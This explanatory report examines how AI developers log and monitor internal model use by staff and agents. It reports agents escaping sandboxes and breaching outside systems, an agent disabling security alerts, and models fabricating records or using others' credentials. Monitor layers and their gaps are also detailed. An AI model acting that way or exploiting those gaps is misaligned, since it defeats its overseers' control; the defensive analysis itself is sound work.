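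Limiting permissions to what the task needs seems the best default for most work, because it reduces the damage that a user, an agent or an intruder can do. Separate identities suit agents that always do the same job. Approval by a second person is worth the delay when a mistake would be very hard to undo.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required the company to limit access to what each job needs, log and review that access, and have several people approve changes to critical infrastructure. A few months later, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* relayed a Financial Times report that employees could access only the projects for which they had specific clearance, under a system called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues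 who also had clearance. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved internet access, to make it harder to take model weights out of the company.

Events in 2026 showed gaps in both measures. The Hacktron researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared code repository, so the tents evidently did not cover everything. OpenAI says it now keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, but it is unclear from the published accounts when it moved that work, or how much was still in the shared repository in July.

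The rule about internet access did not contain OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face incident. Immediately afterwards, the company paused frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments.

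Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, before its own incidents became public. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

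At the end of August, Anthropic was also building controls on internal inference, which is its staff's use of models. The controls are meant to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends. Anthropic's description does not cover employees who weaken the protections on purpose. The controls also would not have stopped Cathedral, which got in through other companies' software in October. Anthropic said Cathedral accessed data that included some business contact details for customers and partners and a set of basic user account records.

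Model weights need the strictest rules, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the company's controls. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists similar measures. Two people have to approve access to the weights, staff log in with physical security keys, and limits on outgoing bandwidth slow the copying of very large files. The public version withholds caveats about six of the ten measures it lists. It also says that the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

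### Security teams as users of the models

How much access security staff need depends on the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes three main security uses of models at OpenAI. Models check code changes for weaknesses and help developers fix them. They sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them. They also search the company's systems for attack paths, chains of weaknesses an intruder could follow, such as a software flaw that leads to an account with too many permissions. People still make the decisions with serious consequences.

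OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how the company combined several of these jobs in an internal security drive involving more than 250 people. Agents first listed the company's systems and searched them for weaknesses. They then tried to reproduce each suspected weakness in a temporary, isolated copy of the system, found the team responsible and prepared a fix for human review. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. About 37% of the findings were duplicates, and agents reproduced only 19.5%. Some of the rest may have been real flaws that agents could not reproduce in the copy, but the number of findings is clearly not a reliable count of flaws.

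OpenAI gave its agents more work without automatically giving them permission to change more. Other companies can do the same. Checking code mostly requires permission to read it, and sorting alerts requires access to the alerts and related logs. Neither should normally require a reduced-safeguard model. Searching for attack paths is more sensitive because the results are useful to an attacker, and reproducing an attack may require a model that will carry it out. A company can therefore reserve reduced-safeguard models for a fairly small part of its security work.

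Some people who need to use the models aren't employees. For example, OpenAI says Cathedral's researchers will use its own models when they test its defences. Outsiders' access needs at least the same limits as employees' access, and probably an earlier end date.

### A two-week grant for testing the login system

Suppose a security engineer at an AI company wants to test the login system that staff and customers use. The ordinary model helps her read the code but refuses to write a working attack, so she asks for a version without cyber filters. Most details of this example follow practices that OpenAI and Anthropic have described.

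| Term | What the grant says |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and confirm weaknesses in the login system |
| Model | One named version, for this engineer only |
| Safeguards | Cyber filters off, all others on |
| Place of work | An isolated copy of the login system with no internet access |
| Data | The login system's code and invented user accounts, with no real passwords or customer records |
| Connectors | Read-only access to one code repository, and permission to draft bug reports |
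| Agent's identity | A separate account for this task, linked to the engineer's name |
| Approval | The head of the login team and a security specialist outside the engineer's team |
| Expiry | 18:00 on the fourteenth day, with no automatic renewal |
| Record | The request, both approvals, the settings for each session, all prompts, answers and tool actions, and every attempted connection |

The head of the login team confirms that the test is genuine and won't disrupt other work. The outside specialist asks whether a weaker model would be enough and whether the limits are strict enough. The engineer can't approve her own request, and she can't change the settings or delete the record once the work begins.

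Before the test starts, the engineer checks that the copy is isolated. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to have the model try to find a way out of the copy, under close supervision and with no internet connection. It also advises them to confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look for other routes. If the copied login page is down, for example, the agent may start probing whatever else it can find.

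The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic recommends phrasing the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In its own incidents, the company had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. An automated monitor also receives the list. If the agent tries anything not on it, the monitor stops the run and alerts someone other than the engineer, because the engineer might have told the agent to do it.

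On the ninth day, the agent finds a way to take over an invented account. The engineer wants to know whether the same attack works on the live system, which may differ slightly from the copy. Her grant doesn't cover this, so she asks for a separate one-hour permission limited to a single test account. A member of the login team watches the test and can stop it. This process takes an extra morning, but otherwise the company would have to give her two weeks of access to the live system for a one-hour test.

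At 18:00 on the fourteenth day, the agent's token stops working and any session still running ends. The company deletes the isolated copy and keeps the findings in a restricted bug tracker. If the engineer needs more time, she applies again and explains what work remains. The grant ends early if she changes jobs or the company replaces the model version.

The engineer could still find a serious flaw, leave it out of her report and sell it, all without exceeding the access she was granted. The company's best chance of finding out would be to compare the transcripts with her report.

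## Recording use and learning what is normal

The company can compare the engineer's transcripts with her report only if the transcripts cover everything her agents did and have not been changed. The record also has to show what she had permission to do.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose the engineer gives her agent a task on the eighth evening of her two-week grant, then goes home. This is an invented record of the session, with the question each entry answers.

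| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The engineer's account, opened with her security key on her company laptop | Who is responsible, and how sure is the company that it was her? |
| Agent identity | Agent B, started by agent A, which the engineer started | Which agent acted, and who or what set it to work? |
| Model version | The one version named in the grant | What was the model capable of? |
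| Safeguards in force | Cyber filters off, all others on | Had anyone weakened the protections, and was that allowed? |
| Stated purpose | Find and confirm weaknesses in the login system | What was she supposed to be doing? |
| Prompts | 17:42: "Look for ways to take over an invented account. Stay inside the test copy." | What did she ask for? |
| Tool actions | 212 commands in the test copy; at 02:14, one attempt to reach the live login server, blocked | What did the agents do? |
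| Data read | 38 files of login code, no customer records | What could she, or an intruder, have learned? |
| Where output went | A draft in the restricted bug tracker | Did anything leave the places where it belongs? |

A reviewer with only the network log would see that something working for the engineer tried to reach a live system, which her grant forbids. The full record makes her look much less suspicious, because it shows that she told the agent to stay inside the copy and that a different agent made the attempt more than eight hours later. The company should probably correct the agents' instructions before it questions her. If her prompt had told the agent to try the real server as well, the same blocked connection would count against her.

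When a session starts, the company has to attach the purpose from the grant and the safeguards from the model's settings to the transcript. Reconstructing them months later is unreliable because settings change and people forget why they asked for access.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents receives the full conversation, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. In a case of suspected theft, that output shows what the agent read and therefore what the user may have learned. A security team would probably still need the login records to find out which device the user was working on.

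Even a complete transcript may not show everything an agent does. If an agent writes and starts a program, the transcript may show only that the program ran. If the program contacts an outside server, the evidence will be in the network log. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, for sensitive work, OpenAI uses an automated investigation that compares the transcript with network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person. Anthropic has expanded what it records on the machines themselves so that it can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

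### When the record names the wrong person

The person's name is probably the most important entry in a usage log for an investigation. It is easy to get wrong because computers record accounts and credentials, and the company has to infer who was using them.

Shared credentials are the simplest problem. If five researchers use the same key to reach a model, the log shows only that someone with the key made a request. The company can avoid this by requiring each person to log in individually and issuing them a key that expires after a few hours. This is less convenient for teams that want to put one key in a shared script, which is a common reason for sharing keys.

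Agents can also use other people's credentials without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor" agents that alter tasks and environments to find out when a model will misbehave. In some of these tests, models did this to complete a task. The auditors were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. If it did happen, the record would name a colleague who had nothing to do with the session.

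When an agent starts other agents, each new one needs its own identifier, its parent's identifier and the name of the person who started the chain. The service that launches agents should add these automatically, since an agent that has to report its own origin may leave it out. OpenAI counts the agents its researchers start and the agents those create, so it can evidently link at least some of them to a person. Parent identifiers aren't enough when one agent asks another for help over Slack, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did. Nobody launched the second agent for that job, so its record has to include the message that prompted the work.

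Activity at three in the morning used to suggest an intruder, but now it may only mean that someone left an agent running. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by June the top 1% of the company's daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. The record should therefore include the time of the person's last instruction as well as the time of each action. Reviewers should also be able to read a long job as a whole, because steps that are harmless individually may be harmful together. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI added monitoring of the full sequence of an agent's actions.

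Some agents run with no natural end point. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists separate agent identities and observability (the ability to see what a system is doing) among the company's measures for running them. The company also has to record who is responsible for such an agent at any given time, because the person who set it up may have moved to another team.

The device, location and login method can expose an intruder using a stolen login from somewhere else, but they are much less useful against one who has taken control of the employee's own laptop. Until investigators know who was using the account, they should write "the engineer's account" rather than "the engineer", and contact her by a route the intruder wouldn't control.

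### How long to keep records, and how to protect them

Linwei Ding's case shows how deleting records early can destroy evidence. Google searched his network activity almost eight months after his last known upload. If it had kept those records for only 90 days, it would have found none of the uploads, and if it had kept them for a year, it would have found roughly the last four months of them. Anthropic also relied on old records when it reviewed the contractor exchanges that its filters had missed.

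But a large store of transcripts is worth stealing. A year of sessions from a security team would contain working attacks, descriptions of unfixed flaws, and perhaps passwords that agents came across. Employees also have an interest in the company not keeping everything they typed, and the law may limit how long it can keep transcripts.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the names, times, model versions and lists of files for two or three years, and the prompts and answers from ordinary coding for a few months. Sessions with reduced-safeguard models justify a longer period because they are few and the possible harm is greater. Once an investigation begins, the company should stop deleting the records involved. The drawback of this compromise is that an investigator who looks back two years can see that someone opened 500 files, but not what she asked about them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't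 appear to have published how long they keep their own staff's transcripts.

Encryption scrambles the stored text so that only someone with the right key can read it. This helps if a thief copies the storage, but not if the thief also holds the keys. The company can therefore have one team run the storage and another control the keys. It can also give each session its own key. A reviewer with permission to read one transcript then can't open the rest, and the company can make a transcript unreadable in every backup by destroying its key. Automated review complicates this, because a system that checks every session must be able to read them all, so it needs at least as much protection as the storage.

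Encryption doesn't stop someone from deleting a record or replacing it. To detect changes, a company can link its records with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The system calculates the code for each record from that record and the previous code:

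code 40 = hash(code 39 + record 40)

If someone later edits record 40, its contents no longer match code 40. The person could calculate a new code 40, but every later code depends on the old one, so those codes would then be wrong. An administrator with full control of the log could still recalculate all of them. To make this detectable, the system sends the latest code every few minutes to a separate computer that other people control. A rewritten log won't match the codes stored there.

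This method can't detect an event that the system never recorded, but the company can check for missing records by comparing totals. If the service that runs the model handled 10,000 sessions yesterday and the log holds 9,990, someone needs to look for the other ten.

The logging also has to happen where neither the agent nor its user can reach it. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. The agent seems only to have misunderstood an innocent request, but it should not have been able to switch the alerts off. In OpenAI's audits, some models also fabricated replacement records without telling the user. An agent's own account of its work is useful to a reviewer, but it can't replace an independent log.

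### What the companies say they cover

In April 2025, when companies had published little about how they monitored internal use, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler argued in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (Adler, 2025) that they should log all of their staff's use of their models. He reviewed the companies' public materials and concluded that internal use was largely unmonitored. He advised readers to assume that a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says it can.

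Adler was mainly worried about what the models might do. Companies were using them to write security-critical code, including the code that keeps the models contained, and a model could weaken that code to escape. At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything concerning. He thought they would soon also need systems that could intervene in the most urgent sessions while they were still under way. The argument for logging applies equally to human misuse, although the analysis would have to look for different things.

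His evidence was weaker than his recommendation, because a company can keep logs without telling anyone. OpenAI's framework of that month required the company to log and review access to its systems, but a log of who used a system doesn't necessarily show what they asked a model to do.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring all but 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that most of the remainder came from custom-built or local setups. The figure covered only coding, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not monitored every use of a model with tools. According to Diario TI, the Hugging Face attack began in cybersecurity evaluations where the company's misbehaviour monitors were not running. The coding figure could therefore have been accurate even if OpenAI's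 monitoring missed the most serious incident of the year.

OpenAI then expanded its monitoring in stages. Part of the expansion concerned reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Tribune reported the state of the monitoring at the end of October, after the company published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

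| Date | Company | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | OpenAI | More than 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol; all use of Astra with tools |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | High-risk evaluations and training, plus "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage" |
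| October 2026 | OpenAI | All internal Codex traffic; every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra; most work with models above GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | All internal deployments that use tools |

OpenAI's November statement is the broadest. Anthropic has not published a number, so its "most" could mean 60% or 99%. Anthropic said it had fallen behind because its staff's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its existing access controls and monitoring. Until the summer, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations, and only after the evaluations finished.

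*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which staff from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined, among other things, what fraction of OpenAI's agent use the company was monitoring. They examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so their work can't confirm the coverage OpenAI claimed in October and November.

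Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published comparable statements about their staff's use. They may record all of it, but by Adler's rule an outsider should assume they don't.

### What the statements leave out

Neither OpenAI's November wording nor Anthropic's covers sessions in which the model uses no tools. A security engineer could ask a reduced-safeguard model to write an attack, copy the answer by hand and run it on another computer. The model would have used no tools, and in these statements neither company says that anyone would review the session.

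Models that researchers run directly on a computing cluster are harder to monitor. Most staff reach a model through a central service, where their use is easy to record. A researcher who can load the model's weights with her own script can bypass that service, and the cluster's logs may then show only how many chips her job used and for how long. The 0.1% of traffic that OpenAI did not monitor came mainly from custom-built and local setups broadly like this. Although that share is tiny, an employee with something to hide would have good reason to use those setups.

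Employees can also avoid being recorded by using personal accounts. An employee can photograph a screen, or paste an internal document into her own account with a rival's chatbot, and her employer will have no transcript. Blocking such services on company laptops helps, but doesn't cover her phone.

The largest gap may be in what the monitors look for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risks from Mythos Preview but explicitly excludes intentional misuse by people. OpenAI's monitors also look mainly for misbehaviour by models. A company can record every session and still not check any of them for signs of a dishonest employee.

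### What ordinary use looks like

To notice unusual use, a company first needs a baseline, which is a description of ordinary use. It might include how much staff use agents, for what kinds of work, with which models and at what times.

OpenAI's June study gives a rough baseline by department. It measured use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In August 2025, less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's AI use was in Codex and the rest was in ChatGPT. By June 2026, Codex accounted for more than 85% of the average employee's output and 99.8% of all the tokens staff generated. If that share has held, OpenAI's monitoring of "all internal Codex traffic" covers nearly everything staff do with the two products, though it may not cover models that researchers run in other ways.

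The study also found that job titles don't reliably predict what people use agents for. More than a quarter of the Codex work by staff in business functions was engineering or coding. It is therefore normal for an accountant to ask an agent to write a program, and a rule that flagged accountants for working outside their job would mostly flag people automating their spreadsheets.

OpenAI's study of its research organisation, published in September, is more detailed. The company sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, such as designing experiments, building code and analysing results, using categories from the research group Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, output of every kind had increased, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring running experiments. High-level planning remained a tiny share. OpenAI also found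 that researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Long sessions without any human input are therefore fairly common, as are sessions in which the researcher keeps correcting the agent.

These results have some weaknesses as a baseline. OpenAI's figures cover most but not all of its researchers' use of coding agents, because the tools change quickly. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI model judged whether the tasks had succeeded and may have made mistakes.

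Neither study gives separate figures for security staff, whose normal work looks most like an attack. In its account, Anthropic says that its staff used Mythos Preview for security, among many other things, but doesn't say how much. A security team therefore has to build its own baseline.

### Describing a team without reading its transcripts

OpenAI's researchers studied Codex use without reading the messages. Automated classifiers sorted them, and the researchers saw only anonymised totals. A security team can use the same approach.

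A model reads each transcript and assigns it one category from a fixed list, such as checking code or sorting alerts. Its output includes no names or quotes. A program then counts the sessions in each category for each team and week, and merges any group with too few people. Managers and reviewers see only the resulting table.

Suppose the table shows that a security department ran 2,000 sessions last week. Of these, 1,300 checked code, 500 sorted alerts, 180 looked for weaknesses and 20 did something else. Looking for weaknesses is clearly part of the department's work, so an engineer there doesn't need to explain a session just because it involved doing so. If the "something else" category grows to 200 the following week, the list probably needs a new category, and someone should ask the department what has changed.

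The minimum group size matters because statistics about a small group can reveal what one person did. If only one engineer has a reduced-safeguard model, a weekly count of sessions with that model is a count of her sessions. In one of its charts, OpenAI left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This was probably to avoid unreliable percentages, but the same rule would protect individuals. A minimum isn't always enough, because someone can identify a person by comparing two tables that are each safe on their own. If one table covers a whole department and another covers everyone except its director, subtracting the second from the first shows what the director did.

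Summaries reduce how much people read about their colleagues, but the company still stores the transcripts, a model still reads them, and somebody has the authority to open them. Summaries also don't help catch a single thief. If one engineer used 20 of those 2,000 sessions to collect another team's secrets, and spread those sessions over the usual categories, the totals would look normal. To find her, the company has to score each session individually and compare it with the baseline.

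### Why a baseline goes out of date

A baseline can become useless within months. According to OpenAI's own figures, between November 2025 and June 2026 median use rose to 56 times its earlier level in the research department, 32 times in customer support, 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal. Suppose a rule written in November flagged any researcher who used ten times the median amount. By June, it would have flagged over half of the department's active users, because the median researcher was using more than five times that limit. A single rule for the whole company would have become outdated faster for researchers than for lawyers, whose use grew much more slowly.

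The kind of work changes as well as the amount. OpenAI's researchers used to take their technical problems to colleagues in a help channel or at office hours. Posts in the channel declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Some of those questions presumably now go to agents, which may read widely across the company's systems to answer them. A monitor that still treated wide reading as unusual would flag more and more honest staff.

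New restrictions can have a similar effect. After OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while that devoted to other models rose by 17.2%. Anyone looking only at the other models would have seen a sudden increase, although researchers had mostly moved their work from Astra-class models.

If the baseline updates itself every week, a patient thief could increase his searches gradually until they counted as normal. It is safer to compare people with colleagues who do similar work on the same model version, and to keep older baselines so that a reviewer can see slow changes. When a new model arrives, the company can start a fresh baseline with the first small group of users. It should expect to revise that baseline once everyone else has access, because early users are likely to be unusually keen.

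## Picking out the sessions that need a closer look

After scoring each session against a baseline, a company still has to decide which scores matter. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in one month, more than people could read, so developers review sessions in stages.

### Review in stages

An automated check that uses little compute looks at every session. A language model then reads the flagged sessions, where a flag means only that a session needs further review. If something still looks wrong, an investigating agent gathers context, such as what the user was working on and what else happened on the network. A person reviews the few cases that remain.

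Each stage uses more resources per session than the one before, so it has to handle fewer sessions. The early stages should err on the side of flagging, because wrongly flagging a harmless session wastes a little computing power, while a harmful session that the first check misses never reaches the later stages.

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had only two stages, a strong model and then a person. The review arrived about 30 minutes after a session, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic also reviewed its agents' sessions after they ended, using several layers of automated review, and people read about thirty summaries a week. A warning could therefore arrive after colleagues had already accepted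 the agent's code.

OpenAI's system had been running for five months by then and had covered tens of millions of sessions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, and that many of these came from OpenAI's own tests. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for dangers such as a model pursuing a coherent hidden plan. A small team can read seven alerts a day, but that count leaves out any sessions the monitor should have flagged and didn't.

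As one check on this, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. That is mildly reassuring about the monitoring of agents, because an engineer whose agent deletes the wrong files has good reason to report it. It is almost no evidence that the monitor catches dishonest staff, because they don't report themselves.

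By August, OpenAI had added a first check that used less compute than the investigation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising.

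OpenAI's account, published on 29 October, describes four automated layers, numbered from zero, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains what each layer does. Staff sessions in Codex take a slightly different path through the layers.

| Stage | What happens there | Internal Codex sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | Skip this layer |
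| Layer 1 | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | All go straight here |
| Layer 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence | Flagged sessions only |
| Layer 3 | An automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents | Included, as sensitive work |
| Human response | Security and training staff examine urgent alerts | Urgent alerts don't page anyone |

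The classifiers in layer 0 are activation probes. A model processes text by calculating long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small program trained to detect patterns in them that tend to accompany bad behaviour. Probes need little extra computation because the model calculates the activations anyway. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, which also causes more false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to layer 1.

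Internal Codex sessions skip the probes because the probes are so sensitive. This is probably an advantage for monitoring staff use, because a model that can follow the conversation reads every session. Two engineers might give an agent identical instructions when only one of them has permission. If the rest of the model's context is also identical, its activations will be the same, so no probe could tell the two sessions apart.

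Layer 1 checks a Codex session when the agent finishes a turn and hands control back to the user, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn can last for hours, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That would be soon enough to interrupt a long attack on another company. But an employee could get an explanation of a secret training method within five minutes, and the check would then provide evidence of the theft only after the fact.

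Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. One looks for security incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an agent entering a system without permission. The other looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study. Neither is meant to find dishonest employees. However, IT之家 reports that OpenAI watches internal use for data leaks and for sensitive information going to unauthorised destinations, so the monitoring does cover some of what a thief might do. It might detect an engineer telling an agent to copy files to his private storage, but probably not an engineer reading a summary on his screen.

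The last row of the table is the weakest part of the system for this purpose. Where paging is on, an urgent alert usually reaches someone within 15 minutes. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every alert. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at night. Most other alerts page staff only during working hours, and those from internal Codex sessions don't page anyone at all. OpenAI can still investigate these sessions, but nobody would see an urgent alert about one until they checked.

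### The replay and the September alert

OpenAI has reported two results from the expanded system. For the first, it ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

The real response was much slower than an alert within half an hour. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents first got around the company's controls and onto the public internet on 8 July. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet.

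But a replay is an easier test than a new attack, because OpenAI strengthened its monitors after studying this incident and so knew what they had to catch. OpenAI also had to assume that someone would act on the alert, an unsafe assumption given that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the real attack.

The second result is better evidence because the alert came during a live training run. In September, a model that should have had no internet access reached the internet through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Still, this is one success, and outsiders don't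 know how many similar escapes the monitors missed.

OpenAI reported both results itself, and both concern agents that misbehaved, not disloyal staff. Nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The company says it also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and made-up transcripts, but it hasn't published detection rates. Outside researchers have examined an earlier version of the system, but not the one that produced these results.

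We probably can't learn much about employees from the results. In both incidents, an agent left an environment it should never have left, so the monitor had a clear boundary to watch. Transformer warns of a malicious insider who persuades a well-behaved model to help steal its own weights. Such an insider might start with systems he is allowed to use, and so might not cross a boundary like that at first.

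The monitors could also draw on the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI describes a model as more "monitorable" if that reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. Employees leave no such record of their own intentions. An agent's reasoning may contain a clue about its user, for example if the agent writes that he seems to want to avoid the logs, but this is only the agent's guess.

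### Why most flags are false

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can flag far more legitimate sessions than harmful ones. The share of all sessions that are harmful is called the base rate, and a flag on a legitimate session is called a false positive.

Suppose a company has 4,000 staff who run 200,000 sessions a day, of which 2 are harmful. These numbers are invented, and two harmful sessions a day is probably far too many for an honest workforce. The first check catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones:

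harmful sessions flagged = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

harmless sessions flagged = 199,998 × 0.005 ≈ 1,000

So a check that correctly clears 99.5% of harmless sessions still produces more than 500 false flags for every real one. If each flag took half an hour to review, the company would need more than 60 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading the transcripts of honest colleagues.

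A second check now reads the flagged sessions. It keeps 90% of the real cases and only 2% of the false ones:

harmful sessions kept = 1.8 × 0.90 ≈ 1.6

harmless sessions kept = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

| Point in the review | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Chance that a session is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 2 | 199,998 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the first check | 1.8 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 560 |
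| After the second check | 1.6 | 20 | about 1 in 13 |

The company now has only about 22 cases a day, few enough for two people to read. Someone whose session reaches a reviewer is still probably innocent. Over 250 working days, the company would wrongly refer 5,000 sessions to reviewers, an average of more than one per employee. It would also miss about 19% of the harmful sessions, because each check lets some through.

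With a more realistic base rate, the reviewers' job gets harder. If there were two harmful sessions a month, they would still see 20 false cases a day but only one real case every two or three weeks. Most people would struggle to stay alert. Reviewers might also start removing rules that never seem to find anything, even though a rule designed to catch a theft that happens once in five years will look useless until the theft happens. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that developers can weaken their monitoring in this way, through decisions that each seem sensible.

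In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson concluded that software for detecting computer break-ins is limited more by how well it avoids false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. The example supports this. Raising the first check's detection rate from 90% to 99% would bring reviewers one extra real case about every six days. Halving its false alarms would spare ten honest employees a day from review and give reviewers twice as long for each case.

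### When two checks make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the second check removes 98% of the false flags it receives. The company might have measured that figure on a random selection of ordinary sessions. But the second check only receives sessions that the first check flagged, and it may wrongly flag the harmless ones for the same reasons the first did.

Say that 400 of the 1,000 false flags are authorised security tests. They contain working attacks, so a model that knows nothing about the permission behind them may reasonably keep half. It keeps 2% of the other 600, as before:

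security tests kept = 400 × 0.50 = 200

other harmless sessions kept = 600 × 0.02 = 12

Reviewers now get 212 false cases a day instead of 20. Only about one case in 130 is real, and the team of two needs at least eleven more reviewers. Nearly all the extra work comes from one department, whose engineers may conclude that the company distrusts them in particular.

Shared mistakes also make the company more likely to miss a thief who needs several sessions, as thieves often do. She probably words all her requests in the same innocent way, so if that wording gets one session past both checks, it may well get the others past too. If she uses three sessions, and each has a 19% chance of getting past both checks, her chance of escaping may stay close to 19%. It would be less than 1% if the three outcomes were independent.

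The random sample can fail for the same reason. In this example, the first check misses one harmful session every five days. If the company sent 5% of unflagged sessions to the second check, as OpenAI does after its probes, one of those missed sessions would reach the second check about every 100 days. If the second check also failed to recognise that session as harmful, the company would conclude that its first check was missing nothing.

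Two models from the same developer may well share blind spots, because they learned from much of the same material. An OpenAI researcher said in March that the company ran several different monitors over each session, including older models. That probably helps, though the weaker models may add less. According to Diario TI, monitors based on OpenAI's Sol model caught significantly more than those based on its Terra and Luna models, although OpenAI admits it tailored the instructions to Sol.

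Giving the later check different evidence may help more than giving it a different model. If both checks read only the transcript, a convincing lie in it can get past both. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis describes a similar problem with human reviewers, who receive an agent's explanation along with its code and tend to accept the explanation. An employee can exploit the same weakness by typing "this is an authorised test" at the top of her prompt. A check that looks up the authorisation in another system or reads the network log doesn't rely on her claim.

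### Why security work is the hardest to judge

A request for a working attack on the login system would stand out in most departments, but not in a security team. Security engineers also read code that belongs to other teams, handle stolen passwords, and write programs designed to avoid detection. They know what monitoring systems flag, so a dishonest engineer could avoid the obvious signs.

Imagine that two engineers at the same company type this request, word for word:

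"Find out how the login service stores its session keys, write a script that can read them, and save the results."

A session key here is the code that keeps a user logged in. Anyone who copies it may be able to use the account without a password. Only the first engineer has permission to make this request, and a reviewer has to check records outside the prompt to find that out.

| Context | Authorised request | Unauthorised request |
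|---|---|---|
| Ticket | An open work ticket from the head of the login team describes this test | The engineer cites a ticket that the team closed three weeks ago |
| Target | An isolated copy of the login service with invented accounts | The live login service |
| Timing | The fourth day of a two-week grant | Twelve days after the engineer's grant ended |
| Destination of output | The restricted bug tracker | A private storage account outside the company |

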